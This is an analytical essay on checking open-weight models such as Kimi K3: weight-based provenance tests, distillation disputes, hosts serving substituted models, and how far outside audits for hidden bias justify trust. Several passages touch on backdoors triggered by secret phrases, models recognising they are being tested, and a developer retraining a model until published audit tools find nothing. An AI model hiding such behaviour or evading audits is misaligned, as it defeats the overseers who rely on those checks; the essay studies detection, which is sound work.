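A model's weights are very informative for checking the developer's account of its training. Two models that start from different random weights end up with largely unrelated weights in corresponding places, even if they learn similar things. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still closely resembles its parent. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes many ways to measure this resemblance. Some compare the weights directly, some compare activations or gradients, and some need only the models' answers.

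*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method for testing whether two models are related by comparing their weights, without running either model. Unrelated models of the same design develop some common structure during training, so the method removes that structure before comparing the weights. On small test models, every fine-tuned, pruned or compressed descendant scored higher than every unrelated model. The method also correctly classified ten public models, three as related to Llama 2 and seven as unrelated.

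Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs only a sample of the weights, 100 to 300 megabytes for a model that would take 15 gigabytes to download in full. It can also identify the parents of a merged model. If someone merges models *A* and *B* in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4, then each sampled weight is

*w* = 0.6*w*(*A*) + 0.4*w*(*B*)

and a computer can solve for the proportions. In one case where the developer had published the true proportions, the tool's estimates were within 0.011. It declines to give a verdict when the evidence is unclear, which is sensible. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises methods that simply pick the most similar candidate or rely on thresholds chosen by experiment. A method that always picks the closest candidate will name a parent even when the real one isn't on the list.

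Suppose a consultancy sells the company a procurement model that the consultancy claims to have built, and a test shows that the model descends from K3. The company then has a strong reason to repeat its supplier tests, because the new model started with every tendency K3 had. It can also compare the two sets of weights to look for what the consultancy added. But ancestry doesn't prove that any particular value survived. Perplexity's R1-1776 descends from DeepSeek's R1, yet it answered everything in Naseh and colleagues' set of censored questions.

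These weight tests can't detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers shares no weights with that model. Thakur and Khoury's method correctly treats such models as unrelated. An investigator can compare the models' outputs instead. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a method that runs each model on 250 texts and measures how similar their predictions are, even if the models have different designs. The paper presents the results as leads for further investigation. Two models may give similar predictions because one learned from the other, or because both learned from the same web pages.

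### The distillation accusations

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, in breach of the providers' terms. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general. They allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

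China rejected the accusations. Its foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the United States of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

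The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although both came out months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. K3's weights can't settle the claim about Moonshot AI, because even if K3 sometimes sounded like Claude, it might have learned that from Claude's answers on public web pages. Anthropic's records of who sent which requests would be much better evidence.

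Even if the accusation is true, K3 need not have Claude's values. The advisory mainly describes the copying of skills such as software engineering and mathematics. But models sometimes pick up other traits from a teacher's answers, so the company could reasonably add Anthropic to the list of parties K3 might favour.

### Whether a host runs the published weights

Many users of open-weight models rent them from a host or a reseller. A host can save money by compressing the weights, which means rounding them to fewer bits, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights. Compression is common and a host may disclose it, so a deviation doesn't prove that the host was dishonest.

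Customers can test for this by comparing a service's answers with answers from the published weights. Even very short answers can be enough. When asked for a random number, for example, models produce some numbers much more often than others, in a pattern that differs between models. Suppose the published weights produce "7" in 40% of samples and a cheaper model produces it in 25%. With 500 answers from each source, the difference is about five times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

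A host that substitutes the cheaper model only occasionally is much harder to catch. If it does so for one request in ten, "7" appears in 38.5% of answers instead of 40%. The customer would need about 19,000 answers from each source for the difference to reach three standard errors. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a low-cost method for auditing resellers on 16 models and tries to estimate the share of requests that go to a different model.

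False accusations are also a serious risk, so a flag from a test is a reason to ask the host what it is running. An honest host may produce slightly different answers from the auditor's copy because it uses different chips or software. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that comparing a service with a single reference copy confuses such differences with substitution, so it requires a test to flag each honest service no more than 10% of the time.

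Protected hardware could provide a more direct answer by letting a host prove which weights it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that turning on this protection reduced tokens processed per second by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. This is far less of a burden than a repeatable training run, and a host could reasonably offer it to customers who want that proof.

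Running the model locally avoids relying on a host, but many people download a compressed copy made by someone other than the developer. A digital signature on such a copy shows who made it but doesn't show that it came from the original weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) counts a copy as verifiable only if an outsider can repeat the compression and get an identical file, which requires the maker to disclose enough about the method and software. If the company uses a compressed K3, it should run the supplier test on that copy, because rounding the weights could change close decisions.

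Open weights make all these checks easier because anyone can produce reference answers, whereas a customer of a closed model has nothing independent to compare the service with.

### What open data and code add without proof

Full openness is useful even when nobody can prove that the weights came from the published data. Zingg and colleagues point out that users can search the data for benchmark questions, review the training code and check whether the order of the examples was manipulated. The company could count how often each supplier appears and read the example answers that recommend one. If the developer was honest but careless, these checks may be enough to find out why the model favors one supplier.

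Users can also repeat part of the training, which Zingg and colleagues mention as an approximate check. This could be quite informative about values. Suppose a fully open model favours Acme, and its developer has published the checkpoint from just before supervised fine-tuning. A user could repeat that stage five times on the published examples, using different random seeds. The new models would not match the original bit for bit, but they should behave much like it. If the original favours Acme in 88% of close cases and the new models do so in 48% to 53%, the developer's account of that stage is probably wrong or incomplete.

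If the new models do favour Acme, the company can remove the examples that mention Acme and train again. If the preference then shrinks a lot, that is good evidence that those examples caused it. Neither experiment would reliably expose a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers, but both suit the broad, persistent tendencies that count as values. The company can't run either experiment for K3 because Moonshot AI has not released the training data.

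## Whether trust in open models follows from inspection

The company may decide that it can't afford most of these tests, and trust Kimi K3 simply because its weights are public. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that openness builds trust by letting outsiders check what developers claim about their systems. But the fact that outsiders can check K3 doesn't mean that any of them have.

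### Warranted trust

People trust a model to do a particular thing, which *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls a contract. Under the paper's definition, a person trusts a model if they believe it can keep the contract and they accept the risk of harm if it doesn't. The company might trust K3 to add up the costs in a bid but not to treat suppliers impartially.

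Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. One test is whether people would trust the model less if it were made worse. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good models often have good interfaces, since a large budget pays for both. But if the developer damaged the model and left the interface alone, this person would trust the model just as much, so their trust is unwarranted.

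Public weights can mislead people about whether a model deserves trust. If K3 secretly favoured the supplier Acme, its weights would be just as easy to download. A company that trusted K3 to be impartial only because its weights were public would therefore trust the biased version equally. This trust would be unwarranted even if K3 happened to be impartial, although in that case it would do no harm.

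The company could gain warranted trust in K3 by studying how it reaches its recommendations, or by relying on test results, its record in use or an expert's opinion. Jacovi and colleagues say that such evidence is only as good as the evaluation behind it. K3 could score highly on a mathematics benchmark whether or not it favoured Acme. A biased K3 would probably fail a test in which the company swaps the suppliers' names, so passing that test is a good reason to trust K3 more.

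Distrust can be unwarranted too. A buyer who rejects K3 only because it is Chinese would reject it even if it were impartial. The developer's country can still be useful evidence, as the research on political censorship shows, but it is much better evidence of how a model answers questions about Tiananmen than of how it answers questions about Acme.

### Privacy, cost and continued access

Having the weights does justify trust in some things. If the company runs K3 on a machine with no outside connection, nobody at Moonshot AI can read the company's bids. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), two congressional committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. The protection comes from controlling the machine, so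 it would be weaker if K3 could send email or browse the web as an agent.

Running the weights locally also protects the company from price rises. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. A customer running DeepSeek's weights on their own hardware would not have paid the increase, but would have had to pay for the hardware and the staff to maintain it.

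A downloaded model is also harder for a government or developer to switch off than a hosted one. In June 2026, a US export-control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for about 20 days, as Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. A new law could still forbid people from using a downloaded model.

All three benefits would be the same even if K3 favoured Acme, so a company could have good reasons to prefer an open model and still know nothing about the model's values.

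### Why people choose open models

Mozilla and the research company SlashData ran the most relevant survey in May 2026, with 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Among those who chose open models, Shrivastava reports that 30% gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy. Up to 42% had some other main reason, which for some may have been the ability to inspect the model. Mozilla also reports that buyers prioritized licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%).

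The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability first among the drivers of adoption, ahead of modifiability, data privacy and security. That may be right for some buyers. But a company that wants auditability could want to check a model for bias, or just to keep a record of its answers for a regulator.

Most research on trust has not examined the effect of inspecting a model. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students in the UK and interviewed four for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* The students' trust depended most on how expert they thought ChatGPT was and how they judged its ethical risks, while transparency had a secondary effect. Trust correlated most strongly with confidence in ChatGPT's ability to cite references, which it was known to do badly. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. ChatGPT is a closed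 model, so the study can't show how public weights would have affected trust.

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) presents a ten-item questionnaire covering three kinds of trust, which are trust based on transparency, trust in a system's usefulness, and trust in how it relates to people. But such a questionnaire measures how transparent people believe AI is, and people can believe AI is transparent without having examined anything.

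In an experiment reported in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 people in Switzerland ask a chatbot running Apertus, a fully open model, about upcoming ballot initiatives. They then invited participants to donate their anonymised conversations for training. Some participants saw a label, modelled on food labels, that summarised where the data came from and what safeguards applied, while others saw an ordinary written notice. The label made no detectable difference, but 91.7% of participants donated, which left little room for an increase. Donating a conversation also isn't the same as trusting a model's values, and because every participant used the same open model, the experiment couldn't test whether openness affected trust.

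None of these studies isolates the effect of being able to inspect a model. An experiment could do so by following Jacovi and colleagues' suggestion to measure trust, change how trustworthy the model really is, and measure trust again. Researchers could recruit 400 procurement staff and give half of them K3 and the other half a copy fine-tuned to favour Acme. Within each half, they would tell 100 people that the weights are public and that they may run any test they like, and tell the other 100 neither. Everyone would then decide how much of a real budget to spend as the model advises.

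If the information about public weights raised trust in both models equally, it would have the same effect as the polished interface. If it led people to run tests and then spend less on the biased copy's advice, their trust would be at least partly warranted.

### What people download

We can also judge how much inspection matters to users by whether they choose models that are easier to inspect. In August 2026, Mozilla found that none of the sixteen open releases it considered notable came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. That result depends on Mozilla's selection, since fully open models such as Apertus exist.

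In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. To avoid counting automated downloads, they counted each user at most once a day per model and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Trained annotators looked up details of the 200 most downloaded models each week. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

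This doesn't necessarily mean that users stopped caring about disclosure. In the earlier period, about three-quarters of downloads were of text-encoding models, which people use to search or classify text rather than to chat. The average model then had only 217 million weights. As people moved to chatbots and image generators, they may have found few good ones with published data, but the lack of data evidently didn't stop them from downloading them.

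Many users also choose copies that someone other than the original developer has altered. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage well-known models. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. An audit of the original weights is weaker evidence about these copies than about the original model.

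Other users never download the weights. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter passes requests to companies that host models, so its customers have only black-box access. These customers benefit from public weights only if someone else examines the weights and the host runs the same file.

### American companies and Chinese models

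In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The chairmen concluded that companies adopt the models because they are inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems.

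Three companies are not a representative sample, and the chairmen want American companies to rely less on Chinese models. Mozilla, which promotes open models, has the opposite interest. Their agreement is more convincing because their interests differ. Both emphasise practical benefits such as cost, and neither presents inspection of a model's values as a main motive.

IANS reports that Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day between its assistant and guests or hosts, and that one model summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, although it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. A company in that position would have a strong reason to check a model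 for bias before adopting it, since acting on a later discovery would be expensive.

The House chairmen warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is a reasonable concern about any model, including an American one. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that their recommendations include evaluating Chinese models systematically and barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Evaluation could give good reason to trust or distrust a model. A ban based on origin would apply to K3 whether it was biased or impartial, although the chairmen also have security reasons for the ban.

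### Relying on other people to look

The company's trust may be warranted even though it hasn't examined K3 itself. Passengers don't inspect aircraft, and few people who use open-source software read its code. They rely on experts who can inspect these things and would report any problems. Jacovi and colleagues accept an expert's opinion as a legitimate basis for trust.

In open-source software, this is called the many-eyes principle. As Zingg and colleagues put it, all bugs are shallow if there are enough independent reviewers. For K3, the argument is that thousands of people can examine the weights, so someone would report a serious bias, and that Moonshot AI knows this and has a good reason not to create one. If the argument is right, the company's trust in K3 passes the test, because the company would stop trusting the model after reading such a report.

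The argument is also stronger because Moonshot AI can't take the weights back. A closed developer can retire an old model before anyone finds what was wrong with it, but people will still have copies of the July 2026 version of K3 in 2030, when they may have much better tools for examining it. A developer that planted a bias would have to expect it to escape detection by every method invented later. This should deter a developer that cares about its long-term reputation, but it can't prevent a bias that the developer doesn't know about.

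For the argument to work, several things have to be true:

- Someone with enough skill and computing power has to examine the model for this kind of bias.
- Their method has to be able to find it.
- They have to publish what they find.
- The news has to reach the people who use the model, and they have to know that it concerns the model they are using.

Anysphere's Composer 2 shows both the strength and the weakness of relying on others to inspect a model. Anysphere built this coding model on a base model from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. According to the House report, the public learned about the connection only after an independent developer identified the base model. An outsider found and reported it, as the many-eyes principle predicts. Until then, a Composer 2 customer who read about a bias in Moonshot's model would have had no reason to worry. The chairmen propose an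 "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help.

The discovery also concerned the model's origin, which is usually easier to establish than its values. Political censorship is a better test of the many-eyes principle. Academics, companies and a US government agency have examined Chinese models for it, including an earlier Kimi model, and published their results. They knew what to look for, and asking a model about Tiananmen is easy. The many-eyes principle seems to work well for biases that people already suspect and can test with ordinary questions.

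It should also work fairly well for a bias that harms someone with the means to investigate. If K3 favoured Acme, Acme's competitors would lose business, and any of them could rent K3 from a host and run the name-swap test. But they would first need to suspect that buyers were using K3, and a small supplier may never find out why it lost a contract.

Few people have a similar reason to search K3 for a bias that nobody suspects. Most companies that evaluate a model want to know whether it can do the job. Even that can be hard. Of the 1,411 developers who answered Mozilla's question about obstacles, 18% mentioned difficulty evaluating or comparing models. Research on smaller models with planted behaviours improves the tools for examining K3, but it doesn't mean anyone has used those tools on K3.

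Download figures don't help either. A million downloads could include a hundred careful audits or none.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

The value of other people's inspection depends on how likely it is that they would have exposed a bias. Suppose the company starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that K3 has a hidden bias. An auditor examines K3 and finds nothing. If the audit would catch a bias with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance is

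P(bias | nothing found) = 0.1 × (1 − *d*) / [ 0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9 ]

If 100 of 1,000 models like K3 are biased, an audit that catches 58% of biases would expose 58 of the biased models and miss 42. It would also pass all 900 unbiased models. Of the 942 models that pass, 42, or 4.5%, would be biased.

Now suppose the company knows of no audit, only that nobody has reported a bias. It guesses there is a 20% chance that someone has run the better audit and would have published a bad result. A biased model would then have a 0.2 × 0.58 = 11.6% chance of exposure. The table compares the cases.

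| What the company knows | Chance that a bias would have come to light | Remaining chance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0% | 10.0% |
| An audit that catches 22% of biases found nothing | 22% | 8.0% |
| An audit that catches 58% of biases found nothing | 58% | 4.5% |
| Nobody has reported a bias, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone ran the better audit | 11.6% | 8.9% |

If no one has published evidence of bias in K3, the company's estimate of the chance that K3 is biased barely changes. The middle column also measures how far the company's trust is warranted. If K3 were biased and the company relied on the lack of published evidence, it would still trust K3 88.4% of the time. If only half of the people who found a bias would publish it, the chance that K3 is biased despite the lack of published evidence would be 9.5%.

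Many audits would help a great deal if they were independent. Ten independent audits that each catch 22% of biases would together miss 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%, of them, and ten clean results would reduce the chance of bias from 10% to 0.9%. But if all ten auditors used the same tool and it always missed the same biases, the first clean result would reduce the chance to 8.0% and the other nine would not change it. The many-eyes principle therefore depends on reviewers who use different methods, and a hundred people running the same benchmark may add very little.

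The 58% and 22% come from AuditBench, where they are the success rate of the best tool and the average across tools on the hardest group of models. They are useful for illustration, but they are not estimates of the chance of finding a real bias in K3. The agent in AuditBench was looking for a behaviour that was definitely there, and it needed only one correct guess out of ten. An auditor who makes ten guesses about K3 has no known answer to check them against, and has to investigate each one.

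False alarms make both flags and clean results less informative. If the better audit also flagged 30% of unbiased models, it would flag 58 biased and 270 unbiased models out of the 1,000, so only 18% of the flagged models would be biased. A model with a clean result would have a 6.3% chance of being biased, compared with 4.5% if there were no false alarms.

The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are also not a random sample of the biases that real models have. A developer who wanted to hide a bias could run all the published tools before release and keep training the model until they found nothing. But AuditBench used a fairly small model as its auditor and limited the auditor's working time, so a well-funded team might do much better.

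The company can also do better by testing for the specific bias it fears. Suppose the 10% chance applied only to a preference for Acme, and the company ran its name-swap test on enough bids to catch a preference of the size it cares about 95% of the time. If K3 passed, the chance of such a preference would fall to about 0.6%. The company can learn more from a modest test for one specific bias than from a general audit, and far more than from an absence of reported problems.

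### Closed models with outside auditors

Customers of a closed model can't examine its weights, so they have to rely on their own prompts and on auditors the developer allows in. This isn't always worse than using an open model. If a competent auditor is known to have examined a closed model and published a clean result, the customer could be in the position described in the table's third row, while the user of an open model that perhaps nobody has examined would be in the fourth.

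Outside bodies do test closed models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has compared how often two versions of Claude Opus recognised that they were being tested. But Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that permission to test doesn't guarantee a thorough audit, and may allow little more than sending prompts. Anyone who can run K3 has better access than prompting alone provides.

A closed developer can also give an auditor things that aren't in a model's weights, such as training data, the reward and earlier checkpoints. These can matter more than the weights. When AI agents investigated the Claude model that put chocolate in its recipes, for example, the training data mattered more. An auditor inside Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore learn more about a closed model than the public can about K3.

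The customer still has to trust the arrangement between the developer and the auditor. Suppose a developer orders five independent audits, each with a 58% chance of catching a bias, and publishes only one clean result. A biased model would get at least one clean result about 93% of the time, so the published result would lower the customer's estimate of the chance that the model is biased only from 10% to 9.4%. The auditor needs the right to publish bad results, and customers need to know how many audits took place. An audit required by law could guarantee both, and Zingg and colleagues count such audits among the few obstacles a malicious developer of a closed model would face.

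Even an honest audit covers only the version of the model that was tested, and the developer of a closed model can change it later. With open weights, the auditor can publish a hash of the file it examined, and a company using the model can check that its copy has the same hash. Other auditors can repeat the tests on that file and challenge the result.

A developer can publish a model's weights and also give an auditor private access to its training materials. Moonshot AI, for example, could let an independent auditor read K3's training data and reward code without publishing them, and the auditor could link its findings to the public weights. A company using K3 could then read the auditor's report on the private evidence and run its own tests on the weights.
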